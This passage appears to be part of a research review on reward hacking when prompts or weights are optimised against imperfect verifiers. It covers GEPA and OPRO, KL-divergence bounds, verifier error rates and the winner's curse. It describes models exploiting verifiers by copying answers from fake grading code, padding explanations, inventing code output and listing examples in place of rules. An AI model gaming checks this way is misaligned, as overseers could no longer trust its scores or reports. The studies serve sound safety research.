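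Biddulph and Carroll conclude that the added instruction is not the main reason prompts beat chains of thought. This conclusion holds for Hinted MMLU but is uncertain elsewhere. One run can't establish a rate, but if 32% were typical, a developer who relied on reading the prompt would miss most of the hacking in Word Chain.

The reluctance of optimiser models is partly good news, because in two of the three environments plain GEPA seldom produced a prompt that hacked consistently. But it is a drawback for another use that Biddulph and Carroll propose, in which developers run a low-compute prompt search on a reward to find and fix exploits before training a model on it. The search may find no exploits only because the optimiser model did not try to find them. Biddulph and Carroll think prompt search has an advantage here because developers can ask for exploits directly, an option with no direct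 counterpart in reinforcement learning.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, show that a readable prompt can miss what is in the data. They told a model to love a certain animal, had it continue lists of numbers, and then searched for a prompt that would make those numbers more likely. A perfect search would recover the original instruction. OPRO, which has a language model write the candidates, produced 20 readable prompts about number puzzles, none of which named the animal. Several methods that use the model's gradients fitted the numbers better but produced gibberish. The animal was recovered only by methods that first trained a numerical prompt inside the model and then had the model put it into words. The best of these succeeded in 18 of 20 runs.

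OPRO's prompts did not improve the fit, so they contained no hidden exploit that worked. The gradient-based results are more worrying because they show that a prompt can be effective without being readable. However, Biddulph and Carroll never saw GEPA produce gibberish, and a black-box user can't run gradient-based methods.

### Exploits that a prompt need not mention

If the task model already has a bad habit, the optimised prompt does not need to encourage it. In an early version of Word Chain, the user asked for a ruthless assessment of each link but did not explicitly ask for a list of flaws. Qwen rarely criticised itself whatever the prompt, so GEPA's prompts did not need to discourage criticism until Biddulph and Carroll made the user's request more forceful. Yoon and colleagues found a similar case with a strict verifier, where DeepSeek V4 Pro replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4" without an optimised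 prompt. A person who read an optimised prompt for that model might therefore find nothing wrong.

Some prompts encouraged an exploit without describing it. One described Qwen as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script", and Qwen then copied the answer in the fake grading code more often. Another included an instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID", which led Qwen to support delusions with pseudoscience. Most of these cases were left over after sanitising, and they caused less hacking than the full prompts. A prompt for the early version of Word Chain banned weak links and also required chains of exactly three words. When Qwen couldn't satisfy both rules, it typically used a weak link and didn't mention it. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful reader would notice that such lines look odd. That seems likely for the jargon, but a conflict between two sensible-sounding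 rules would be harder to spot.

These results all come from a single task model. Biddulph and Carroll expect other models to behave similarly, because the exploits are easy to follow once the prompt explains them. But a prompt shows only what the search had to add, which depends on what the model already does and how well it follows instructions. The same reward could therefore produce a prompt that spells out the exploit for one model but not for another.

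A search can also do harm by deleting text, as when a faulty label led Wahi's optimiser to remove correct tax rules. The new prompt contained no suspicious line, and sanitising could not have restored the rules because it only removes text. A developer would have had to compare the new prompt with the old one and ask why the rules were gone.

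## Does changing only the prompt limit how far a reward can be exploited?

People who read an optimised prompt can miss an exploit, so it matters how much harm an unnoticed one can do. A common view is that prompt search should do less harm than reinforcement learning because the task model's weights stay fixed. A prompt can only draw on what the model can already do, whereas training can make very rare behaviour common. The opposing view is that one sentence in the instructions can redirect every answer. For example, a model that obeyed the nine-word instruction "Reply with three lines, each containing only a hyphen" would never give a useful reply.

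Wahi examines this disagreement in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, which compares three ways to raise a score: training the weights, best-of-N sampling and rewriting the prompt. Wahi concludes that none of them is always the safest. The argument is mostly mathematical and can be followed with small numbers.

### A limit on how far the score can drift

Wahi measures the verifier's overestimate by the gap between two averages on the same scale:

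gap = average proxy reward − average true reward

In the bullet-point example, the gap was 0.1 for the starting prompt and 1 for the hyphen prompt.

The gap can't change much if the model's answers hardly change. The usual measure of how much they change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probability of each possible answer before and after:

KL = sum over all answers of: new probability × ln(new probability / old probability)

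The KL divergence is 0 if every probability stays the same. Suppose a model answers a question "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and a new prompt changes the split to 60% and 40%. The KL divergence is 0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8, or about 0.02. For a whole task, Wahi averages the divergence over the questions.

The limit on the gap follows in four steps:

1. An answer's error is its proxy reward minus its true reward. The gap is the average error.
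2. Let M be the width of the range that contains all the errors. If both rewards lie between 0 and 1, errors lie between −1 and 1, so M is at most 2.
3. If a share s of the probability moves from some answers to others, the average error changes by at most M × s. The change is largest when all of that share moves from the answer with the lowest error to the one with the highest.
4. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, states that s is at most √(KL / 2).

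Therefore:

change in gap ≤ M × √(KL / 2)

With M = 2 and KL = 0.02, the gap can change by at most 2 × √0.01 = 0.2. The yes-or-no example can reach this limit. If the verifier passes the wrong answer, "yes", and fails the right answer, "no", the errors are 1 and −1. The gap then rises from 0 under the old prompt to 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 under the new one.

M is smaller for a verifier that makes only one kind of mistake. If it sometimes passes wrong answers but never fails right ones, all errors are 0 or 1, so M is 1 and the limit is 0.1. If M is infinite, there is no limit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when a reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that larger errors become rarer only slowly, a model can earn arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty while being no more useful than before. Pass-or-fail verifiers avoid this problem because their errors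 can't exceed 1.

The bound limits only how much the gap changes, not any gap that already existed. It also can't prove a gain is real when rewards are pass-or-fail. At a KL divergence of 0.02, at most a tenth of the probability moves, so the pass rate can rise by at most 0.1. Unless the verifier makes no mistakes, the bound allows the gap to widen by at least as much, which could account for the whole gain.

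### A short prompt can be a large change

The bound holds for any method that controls the KL divergence. RLVR often includes a penalty on this divergence, but GEPA does not. Developers who want to restrain a prompt search are more likely to limit the length of the prompt or the number of edits. Wahi explains that neither limit guarantees the bound, because a one-line instruction can change the answers a lot, while a long addition may hardly change them.

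The hyphen prompt shows how large the mismatch can be. Suppose the model would have given the three-hyphen reply one time in a million under the starting prompt and always gives it under the new one. The KL divergence is then ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8. With M = 2, the bound allows the gap to change by up to 5.3. This rules out nothing, because the gap between two rewards that each range from 0 to 1 cannot change by more than 2. The bound becomes uninformative once the KL divergence reaches 2.

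Harmless prompts can pass that point too. The KL divergence of a whole answer is the sum of the average divergences at each token, so an average of 0.01 per token adds up to 2 over 200 tokens. An instruction to use British spelling could cause that much divergence without making any answer more or less correct.

An early study, *What's the Magic Word?* (2023), measured how much short prompts can change which token a model predicts next. Prompts of four tokens or fewer made some of the least likely tokens the most likely. The study covered single tokens, not whole answers, but it shows that limiting a prompt to a few words does not guarantee a small effect.

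Limits on edits have other loopholes. One edit can replace a whole page, and a limit on each round still allows a large change over many rounds. Controlling the KL divergence directly would require the probabilities of the answers, which the provider of a closed model may not reveal. A black-box user can compare samples of answers before and after the prompt changes, but may have no practical way to calculate the bound.

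### Why more freedom means a worse worst case

Wahi's second result supports the common view more directly. If training can produce every behaviour that a prompt can, and others besides, then the largest gap that training can reach is at least as large as the largest gap that a prompt can reach, because training can also produce the worst prompt's behaviour.

The first condition is that training can reproduce everything a prompt can do. This is plausible, since a developer can train a model to imitate its own answers under a prompt, but it depends on the training method and the available compute. The result also covers only the worst behaviour available, which a search may never find. A larger set of options can take longer to search. Reinforcement learning usually scored higher than GEPA on the proxy reward in Biddulph and Carroll's experiments. However, it also used far more calls to the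 task model, so their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the weights fixed.

A method that moves the model further also doesn't necessarily have a worse worst case. Wahi gives a counterexample with three possible answers, all useless, so the true reward is always 0. The verifier wrongly gives answer 2 a score of 1, so the gap between the verifier's score and the true reward equals the probability of answer 2. Both methods can leave the model at its starting point, but one can otherwise make only a long move and the other only a short move.

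| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | KL divergence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Long move | 0.700 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.280 | 0.150 |
| Short move | 0.333 | 0.400 | 0.267 | 0.013 | 0.400 |

The long move goes about 20 times as far as the short one, but it leads away from the verifier's mistake. The method that can make the long move has a worst gap of 0.333, which it reaches by not moving. The method limited to the short move has a worst gap of 0.4.

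### Five answers and two faulty verifiers

In a larger example from Wahi, all three methods maximise a faulty score for a model with five possible answers. The score is either proxy A, which overrates two answers that are rare at the start, or proxy B, which overrates the most common one.

| Answer | Starting probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
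| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The average true reward starts at 0.3085. A stand-in for weight training can change each answer's probability separately, in proportion to exp(λ × proxy reward), with λ up to 20. Best-of-N sampling can draw up to 4,096 answers.

A single number, t, stands in for the prompt and ranges from −2 to 2. It multiplies the probabilities of answers a to e by exp(−t), 1, exp(t), exp(1.5t) and exp(2t), which are then rescaled to sum to 1. Raising t makes d and e more common, along with c, the best answer, while lowering it makes answer a more common. The search chooses the value of t with the highest proxy reward.

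The table shows the true reward when each method reaches its limit. Wahi reports the figures for proxy A and the prompt-like figure for proxy B, and the other two figures follow from the same formulas.

| Method | True reward under proxy A | True reward under proxy B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.309 | 0.309 |
| Prompt-like dial, t up to 2 either way | 0.603 | 0.042 |
| Weight-like change, λ = 20 | 0.398 | 0.095 |
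| Best of 4,096 answers | 0.100 | 0.000 |

Under proxy A, the common view looks right. Best-of-N sampling does well at first, with a true reward of 0.680 at eight answers, but larger samples almost always include answer e, which the proxy ranks first. The true reward falls to about 0.29 at 100 answers and approaches 0.100 at 4,096. Turning the prompt-like dial can't isolate answer e, so the true reward ends at nearly twice its starting value.

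Under proxy B, the same dial reduces the true reward to almost zero, and does worse than the weight-like change. The answer that proxy B overrates was already common, so a restricted method could reach it easily. The dial also moved the model less, with a KL divergence of 0.44 against 1.22 under proxy A. The bound therefore permits a larger change in the gap under proxy A (0.78) than under proxy B (0.44), but the actual change was 0.20 under proxy A and 0.39 under proxy B. Judging by KL divergence alone would have wrongly identified proxy A as the greater risk.

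The good result under proxy A also depends on the upper limit Wahi set for t. If t could go up to 4, the proxy reward would rise further, to 0.92, while the true reward would fall to about 0.40, almost the same as for the weight-like change.

This example is arithmetic on invented numbers, with no language model involved. Wahi acknowledges that real prompts don't work like a dial. The example proves that fixed weights don't guarantee safety, but it gives no evidence about which of the two proxies real verifiers resemble more.

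### Finding loopholes with and without training

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, compared weight training with methods that don't change the weights. They built 72 simulated settings in which a model earns points under written rules, such as those for airline tickets or drug patents. Of these, 32 use real rules with later amendments removed, so Liu and colleagues could check whether the model rediscovered the loopholes those amendments had closed. The other 40 have planted loopholes, half in realistic settings and half in invented worlds.

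The model, a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, reads the rules and the scoring system and writes a plan. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, identifies the actions the plan involves, simulates their results under fixed rules and adds up the points. This isn't a strict verifier, because a language model interprets the plan. Whenever a plan exploits a loophole, the program adds a rule against it.

Each method could try 60 plans per setting. Reinforcement learning updated the weights after every six plans. Repeated prompting received a growing list of new rules in the same way but kept the weights fixed. Best-of-N sampling wrote all 60 plans at once, and an evolutionary search combined and altered its highest-scoring plans. The table shows the percentage of known loopholes that each method found.

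| Method | Real rules | Planted, realistic | Planted, invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3 | 52.0 | 52.1 |
| Best-of-N sampling | 53.8 | 44.2 | 60.6 |
| Repeated prompting | 42.8 | 46.5 | 50.9 |
| Evolutionary search | 53.4 | 52.4 | 59.5 |

Reinforcement learning found the most loopholes in the real rules, and a larger share of its plans matched a known loophole. It had no overall lead on the planted loopholes, and it was 8.5 points behind best-of-N sampling in the invented worlds.

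In one setting of the study, about social-media engagement, reinforcement learning scored 25 times as high as repeated prompting, whose best score was 720. The model earns a point for every 1,000 views in this setting, so scores can grow very large and their ratio is a poor guide to other rewards. Wahi also warns against treating the ratio as a general multiplier for reinforcement learning.

The comparison also does not test prompt optimisation. Liu and colleagues adapted their evolutionary search from the prompt optimiser EvoPrompt, but their search evolves plans, not instructions. Repeated prompting changes the prompt only by adding rules against the last exploit. Unlike GEPA, none of the methods looks for a reusable instruction that raises the score. The study does show that a reward can still be exploited widely when the model's weights are fixed, since 60 plans from an untrained model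 covered more than half the loopholes in the real rules.

Some evidence suggests that training adds a more general skill. The best version of the model trained only on the real rules found over 15 points more of the planted loopholes than models trained on the planted settings. An optimised prompt might also contain general advice on finding loopholes, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

They did test KL penalties of five strengths in three of the settings. The model found between 67% and 73% of the loopholes with a penalty and 70% without one. This is consistent with Wahi's bound, because a penalty discourages drift but doesn't set a maximum. The penalties may have made little difference because many of the loopholes were close to what the model would have written anyway, as with the overrated common answer under proxy B.

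*Naive Prompt Optimization* (Chang and Chen, 2026) compared prompt search with weight training, but it measured performance on ordinary tasks rather than exploitation. Its method keeps a single prompt, which a teacher model repeatedly revises after reading the task model's attempts. This method matched or beat GEPA with fewer rollouts, and its advantage grew with stronger teachers. In interactive games, GRPO did better on some tasks that were less suited to prompt optimisation.

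The GRPO result fits the idea that a prompt can't bring out everything that training can. But the effect of stronger teachers suggests that what a prompt search achieves depends partly on the model writing the prompts. If the same is true of exploits, a better optimiser model may find exploits that an earlier search missed, even if the task model's weights haven't changed.

### One instruction for many questions

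The same prompt has to serve every question, and this different kind of restriction may offer some protection. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied the equivalent restriction in training a model's weights, which are also shared across all questions. They trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a verifier that always accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

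Before training, 12.8% of the rewarded answers were wrong. When each accepted wrong answer worked on only one problem, training reduced this share to 2.5%. When the same wrong answer worked on all 64 problems, the share was 16.0% after training, but it varied so much between runs that the rise from 12.8% could be chance. Other training settings produced a clear increase. When each problem had its own parameters, the number of problems sharing a wrong answer made almost no difference.

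This happens because every problem that accepts a wrong answer pushes the shared weights towards it, and every problem that rejects the answer pushes them away. In a simplified version of their analysis, the wrong answer becomes more likely roughly when the share of problems that accept it exceeds the model's current pass rate.

A similar threshold applies to a prompt that tells the model to give the same reply to every question. If the current prompt passes 70% of questions, the search discards the new prompt if the verifier accepts that reply on 30% of them, but keeps it if the verifier accepts it on 80%. The threshold rises as the current prompt improves, so the search may discard a crude exploit that it would have kept earlier.

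This protection fails if the prompt can specify when to use the exploit. GEPA's prompt for Targeted Sycophancy had separate rules for trusting and sceptical users. A narrow exploit can therefore remain in a shared prompt if the task model can recognise the questions where the exploit works.

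## Which verifier errors mislead the search?

A verifier's error rate matters less than whether its errors depend on the prompt. A verifier that misjudges 20% of answers can still rank every prompt correctly if its errors are equally likely under every prompt, while one that misjudges 2% can put a worse prompt first if its errors favour that prompt.

### Error rates that stay the same

Let a be the share of wrong answers that a verifier passes, and b the share of right answers that it fails. Acc(p) is the verifier's average score for prompt p, so true accuracy needs its own symbol. Let T(p) be the share of answers under p that are really right. Right answers pass at a rate of 1 − b and wrong answers at a rate of a, so:

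Acc(p) = (1 − b) × T(p) + a × (1 − T(p)) = a + (1 − a − b) × T(p)

Assume a verifier accepts wrong answers at rate a and rejects correct answers at rate b, and both rates are the same for every prompt. The difference between two prompts' scores is then their difference in true accuracy multiplied by 1 − a − b. The more accurate prompt scores higher when a + b is below 1. When a + b is exactly 1, all prompts score the same, and when it is above 1, the less accurate prompt scores higher and the search selects it.

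Constant errors don't change which prompt is best, but they increase the number of answers a search needs to identify it. Suppose prompt A has a true accuracy of 0.70 and prompt B 0.60. With a and b both at 0.05, the prompts score 0.68 and 0.59. With both at 0.40, they score 0.54 and 0.52. The order is still right, but the search would need more than 25 times as many answers to detect the difference as reliably as with a perfect verifier.

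Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, found that the same factor, 1 − a − b (Youden's index), governs a simplified model of GRPO training. If it is positive, training is slower but eventually reaches the same accuracy as with a perfect verifier, and if it is negative, accuracy collapses. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems with artificial verifier errors, training switched from raising accuracy to lowering it at about the predicted error level.

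### When the prompt changes the error rate

Now suppose that prompt B leads the model to write in a style that the verifier tends to pass, so that a rises to 0.40 for B alone, while b stays at 0.05. B's score becomes 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.60 = 0.73, which is higher than A's 0.68 even though B gets ten more answers wrong per hundred. B would score higher than A with any a above 0.275.

Among the answers that pass, about 2% are wrong under A and 22% under B. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that correctness falls while reward rises if, and only if, this share grows fast enough to outweigh the extra passes. The paper also proves that the problem can't be detected from the verifier's own record, which would look the same if every passed answer were right. Both results apply to prompt search too. Unlike the KL bound, the formula for Acc(p) doesn't require a developer to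 know how far the prompt has moved the model's answers, but estimating a and b means marking some answers independently.

A strict verifier passes the same wrong answers every time, so *a* depends on which wrong answers the model gives, and the prompt affects that. For example, in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) tested a 1-billion-parameter model on the 1,319 GSM8K test questions under three prompts, without changing its weights. The last column is calculated from Hou's figures.

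| Prompt | Right answers | Replies in the required format | Wrong answers that a format check would pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and a request for a boxed answer | 0.23% | 17.4% | 17% |
| Instructions without examples | 0.08% | 62.6% | 63% |
| Instructions with three worked examples | 18.27% | 94.2% | 93% |

A format check would correctly rank the prompt with examples first. But it would give a score of 0.63 to a prompt that produced only one right answer in 1,319. Some replies to that prompt had HTML fragments between the answer tags.

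### Random flips and format-only rewards

Hou then trained the model with GRPO for 80 steps, using the prompt with examples and one of three rewards. Every result below comes from the exact verifier, whichever reward was used in training.

| Training reward | Accuracy | Share of the exact reward's gain |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.183 | – |
| Exact answer check | 0.444 | 100% |
| Exact check with 10% of verdicts flipped at random | 0.421 and 0.459 | 91% and 106% |
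| Format only | 0.260 and 0.225 | 30% and 16% |

The paired figures come from two runs, but the exact reward was run only once, so the 106% is probably due to chance. With the format-only reward, 97% of replies had the right format, but accuracy rose less than a third as much as with the exact reward.

Hou uses the same algebra as above to explain why the flips are harmless. Random flips shrink the difference in average reward between right and wrong answers and add a constant to both, and GRPO cancels both effects when it calculates each answer's advantage. A constant or a uniform shrinkage also doesn't affect a search that only compares average scores, provided it has enough answers.

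Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found similar tolerance on Python problems. They grouped a model's answers by question and reversed all the test results in randomly chosen groups. With up to 20% of groups reversed, an 8-billion-parameter model finished within one point of its score with clean rewards, although the uncertainty at 20% allows for a loss of up to 2.9 points. Performance dropped substantially at 40%.

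They also replaced the tests with an LLM judge that predicted whether the code would pass. The model's best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 with the real tests. These were single runs, and the two judges differed in how often they erred and in what way.

### Mistakes that a model can trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted consistent mistakes in a verifier for decimal arithmetic and used it to train two models. When the verifier failed every right answer written in English, one model switched to Chinese and still learned the arithmetic, but later. When it passed any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models mostly kept reasoning correctly but stopped improving too early. When it passed any answer containing "python" instead, the models wrote code and made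 up its output, and their accuracy fell to almost zero.

Lowering a verifier's error rate can make training worse. One verifier accepted answers within a set distance of the right one, on either side. Restricting it to one side halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but training went worse. According to Egashira and colleagues, the result depends mainly on how common the rewarded behaviour is at the start and whether it tends to accompany right answers. Rarity probably offers less protection in prompt search, because a prompt can include an instruction to produce a rare behaviour.

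Li and colleagues found that true accuracy after training could differ by up to 38 points between two corrections that removed the same number of verifier errors. Fixing the verifier's errors on wrong answers that the model gave to many questions helped more than fixing its errors on wrong answers the model seldom gave.

Mistakes in a real test suite did much less damage in Zhang's (2026) *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 Python tasks with either the original tests (about three per task) or a replacement set (about 105 per task). The original tests inflated the reward by 8.4 points, but the two versions of the model differed by only 0.2 points on new tasks, with a statistical upper limit of 0.75.

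Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the larger test set's extra tests and confirmed real bugs in 48%, so at least some of the inflation was real. But the untrained model already made the same mistakes, and training did not make them more common. If such mistakes were equally common under every prompt, they would act like a constant a and not change the ranking. Zhang tested only small models and short tasks, so results could be worse elsewhere.

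### Lists in place of rules

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) uses a task with an obvious shortcut. The model reads descriptions of trains, some heading east and some west, and must find a rule that separates them, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". A weak verifier checks only whether the answer labels the given trains correctly, so it also accepts an answer that just lists the eastbound trains.

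The stricter verifier renames all the trains and cars and tests the same answer again. An answer that states a real rule still passes, but one that lists the old names fails. An answer that passes the weaker verifier but fails the stricter one counts as a shortcut.

GPT-5-mini took more shortcuts at higher reasoning effort. The table covers 1,000 tasks at each setting, and the last column can be calculated from the other two.

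| Reasoning effort | Real rules found | Shortcuts | Share of wrong answers that pass the weak check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 55% | 0 | 0% |
| Medium | 68% | 32 | 10% |
| High | 80% | 83 | 40% |

The weights stayed the same throughout, so this is evidence of what can happen without training. More effort raised true accuracy by about 25 points and the weak verifier's score by about 33. RLPE's prompts also seem to work largely by getting the task model to reason more, so a prompt search could plausibly raise both accuracy and a in the same way.

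Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to RLVR because they found none in models trained without it. Their comparison of existing models is weaker evidence for this than it first appears. GPT-5-nano produced nearly three quarters of the shortcuts, GPT-5 produced only four, and two of the three OLMo models trained with RLVR produced none. Helff and colleagues also had to assume how OpenAI trained its models.

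Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, one with each verifier. In the copy trained with the weak verifier, the weak verifier's reward diverged from the strict verifier's after about 250 steps, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10 by step 500. The copy trained with the strict verifier showed almost no gap.

### Optimistic verifiers

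*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) calls a verifier optimistic if its scores for a set of test answers are higher on average than the true scores. Measuring this required a task for which a program could calculate the true score exactly.

They chose explanations of access decisions. A policy allows or blocks an AI agent's action based on features such as the user's role and whether a message contains personal data. There are 124,416 possible combinations of features, few enough for a program to check them all. For each decision, this exact oracle lists every minimal sufficient reason, meaning a set of features that settles the decision whatever the others are, with none to spare. A model then explains the decision in two to four sentences, and the oracle calculates:

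precision = cited features that belong to a minimal reason / all cited features

recall = the largest share of any one minimal reason that the explanation cites

true reward = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), minus penalties for excessive length or the wrong decision

For example, one explanation cited eight features when only three mattered. Its precision was 0.375 and its recall was 1, so its true reward was 0.55. A verifier that checked only whether the cited features were sufficient gave it the maximum reward.

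Arunkumar and colleagues made seven kinds of faulty verifier and trained a 4-billion-parameter model against them. The model's true reward started at 0.731. In the table, bias is the average overestimate, and ranking error is how often the verifier prefers the worse of two test explanations, counting ties as half. The table omits one kind, which confuses related features, because it did little harm.

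| Verifier | Bias | Ranking error | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Sufficiency only | +0.185 | 0.209 | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Recall only | +0.052 | 0.193 | 0.692 |
| Right decision only | +0.163 | 0.453 | 0.714 |
| Random errors on 5% of features | −0.027 | 0.080 | 0.821 |
| Random errors on 15% of features | −0.060 | 0.192 | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Policy with a rule missing | −0.083 | 0.066 | 0.875 and 0.840 |
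| LLM judge | −0.067 | 0.090 | 0.865 |

The sufficiency and recall checks led the model to pad its explanations with irrelevant features. In one run with the sufficiency check, the verifier's score reached 0.940 while the true reward fell to 0.667. The check on the decision alone gave almost every explanation the maximum score, so the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps.

The paper's title emphasises optimism, but ranking error looks at least as important. Random errors on 15% of features, which affect about 80% of explanations when each has ten features, made the verifier pessimistic. Yet they did about as much damage as the sufficiency check, which had a similar ranking error. Arunkumar and colleagues calculate that optimistic verifiers do 2.3 times as much damage for the same ranking error, but only after adjusting for training steps that produced no update. That adjustment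 has no clear counterpart in prompt search.

The loss in true reward also varied. Sufficiency-only training gave a true reward 0.218 lower than exact training in the original experiment, but between 0.017 and 0.096 lower in ten runs with different software, models and settings.

Arunkumar and colleagues also cite an earlier prompting study, in which models from 14 billion parameters to the largest available explained such decisions with a precision of about 0.50 to 0.54. Roughly half the features the models mentioned were irrelevant, and larger models did no better. These figures don't show what prompt optimisation would do, but the sufficiency check is more informative, because the instruction "Mention every feature" would satisfy it without any training.

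### Picking the best of many

Searches also mislead by selection. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, analysed best-of-N sampling with a verifier whose score P is correlated with true quality G. They assume that P and G follow a joint normal distribution, with both scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the correlation is ρ, then:

G = ρ × P + √(1 − ρ²) × Z

Here Z is the part of quality that the verifier does not measure. Choosing the candidate with the highest P does not select for Z, so the winner's Z still averages 0. The winner's expected quality is therefore ρ times what it would be with a perfect verifier. With 16 candidates, the expected gain is about 1.77 standard deviations with a perfect verifier and about 0.88 with one that has a correlation of 0.5.

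When N is very large, an imperfect verifier needs about N^(1/ρ²) candidates to match a perfect verifier choosing from N. For ordinary values of N, this formula overstates the number needed, by up to 24 times in one test.

The result depends heavily on the assumption of a normal distribution. In Reddy and Karmakar's experiments, one verifier with a correlation of about 0.5 achieved 0.32 of a perfect verifier's result, while LLM judges with a correlation of about 0.12 achieved 0.74. The formula also predicts that more candidates always help if there is any positive correlation, however weak, but in a small programming task the true quality of a learned verifier's choices peaked at around 512 candidates and then fell. An exploit breaks the assumption because it gives bad answers a disproportionate share of the highest scores.

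Even random errors do harm in this kind of selection. When Hou used the 10%-flip verifier to choose among 32 answers to each question, selection kept only 57% of the possible gain, although training had kept nearly all of it. A prompt search averages many verdicts for each prompt before it picks a winner, so random flips should do less harm than in Hou's test if the validation set is large. Averaging doesn't help if the verifier wrongly rewards a style on every question.

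### What carries over from weight training

Most of these experiments changed a model's weights, so they are only indirect evidence about prompts. The formula for Acc(p) applies fully to prompts, as do measurements of the verifier itself, such as how often it ranks a padded explanation above a precise one. Hou's three prompts and the GPT-5-mini results also involve no training.

The sizes of the losses don't carry over to prompt search because they depend on the learning rate, the number of steps and how GRPO turns rewards into updates. Training can also strengthen a habit gradually through thousands of small changes, whereas a prompt search needs an instruction that the task model will follow. But a verifier that passes everything would stall both GRPO and GEPA, because no answer or revision could score higher than another.

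### What each kind of check leaves out

The errors most likely to depend on the prompt come from what a check does not test. On that basis, common criteria rank as follows, from safest to easiest to exploit.

| Check | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|
| Proof checker | Whether the formal statement is the one the user meant |
| Exact answer | The reasoning, and any mistakes in the answer key |
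| Test suite | Behaviour on inputs that no test covers |
| Format rule | Whether the answer is right or useful |

Reddy and Karmakar write that a proof checker "cannot be flattered", but a task model that also writes the formal statement can write an easier one and prove that instead.

Exact-answer checks are nearly as safe when the answer is hard to guess and the answer key is correct. Multiple-choice questions are weaker because a blind guess often passes. Exact-answer checks also reject some correct answers. Plesner and colleagues note that a plain text comparison would reject 1/e² − 1/6 if the key has the equivalent (6 − e²)/(6e²). A prompt can therefore gain points by getting the model to match the key's notation.

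Test suites vary more in reliability. Zhang cites an audit of two public sets of coding tasks in which the tests for 25% to 28.5% of the tasks examined accepted at least one wrong solution. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) adds that a verifier can reward wrong code if it runs only the tests the model can see, or treats printed output as proof that the code works. Helff and colleagues' weak verifier has a similar flaw, since it tests a rule only on the trains the model has already seen.

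Format rules come last because they leave the most unchecked, as with the empty bullet points and the over-tight prompts on IFEval-Hard. Adding a content check reduces what goes unchecked. Yoon and colleagues describe earlier methods that do this with a learned reward model or an LLM judge, which requires running another model throughout training.

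## Do the gains hold on new questions and other models?

A prompt can get the highest score in a search by luck, even if the verifier never makes a mistake. Its score is then lower on new questions. This failure to generalise differs from reward hacking, where the score usually stays high on new questions because the verifier makes the same mistakes on them.

### The best of 20 equal prompts

Suppose a search scores 20 prompts on 50 questions each, and every prompt has a true accuracy of 0.60. The scores vary by chance, with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or about 0.07. The highest of the 20 scores is on average about 1.87 standard errors above the true accuracy, so the winning prompt would score about 0.73. On new questions, it would score about 0.60 on average. With 500 questions per prompt, the winning score would be about 0.64.

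This example assumes that chance affects each prompt's score independently. A real search usually tests the prompts on the same questions, and revisions of one prompt tend to succeed and fail on the same ones, which makes the winner's apparent lead smaller.

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured the effect in GEPA, using fixed scoring rules. They used Qwen3.5-4B as the task model and tested the prompts GEPA returned on 600 questions the search had never used. The TREC task is to classify a question by type, and the Banking77 task is to identify what a bank customer's message is about. The table shows gains in percentage points when GEPA had only 16 validation questions.

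| Task | Gain on the 16 validation questions | Gain on 600 other questions |
|---|---|---|
| TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 |

With 256 validation questions, the two measures differed by at most 3 points. Using only 16 made GEPA's reported progress too optimistic, but its real gains were about the same as with 256, perhaps because scoring each prompt on fewer questions let it try many more prompts. MIPROv2 did do worse with the small set, gaining 5.8 points on TREC instead of 11.4. The gains that Agrawal and colleagues published for GEPA are not affected, because they come from separate test questions.

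The inflation matters most when the starting prompt is already good. When Hu and Tang restarted GEPA from the best prompt it had found, again with 16 validation questions, the reported gain was 25 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the real gains were 1.6 points on TREC and 4.1 on Banking77.

Giummarra and colleagues estimated how much luck alone would raise scores in their DeepSeek runs. On HotpotQA, GEPA compared nine candidate prompts on 100 questions, and luck would typically add 2.6 points to the best one's composite score. The actual gain was 1.3 points, and it disappeared on the test questions. On MATH-500, luck would add more than 4.9 points only one time in 20. The actual gain was 6.0 points, and most of it remained on the test questions.

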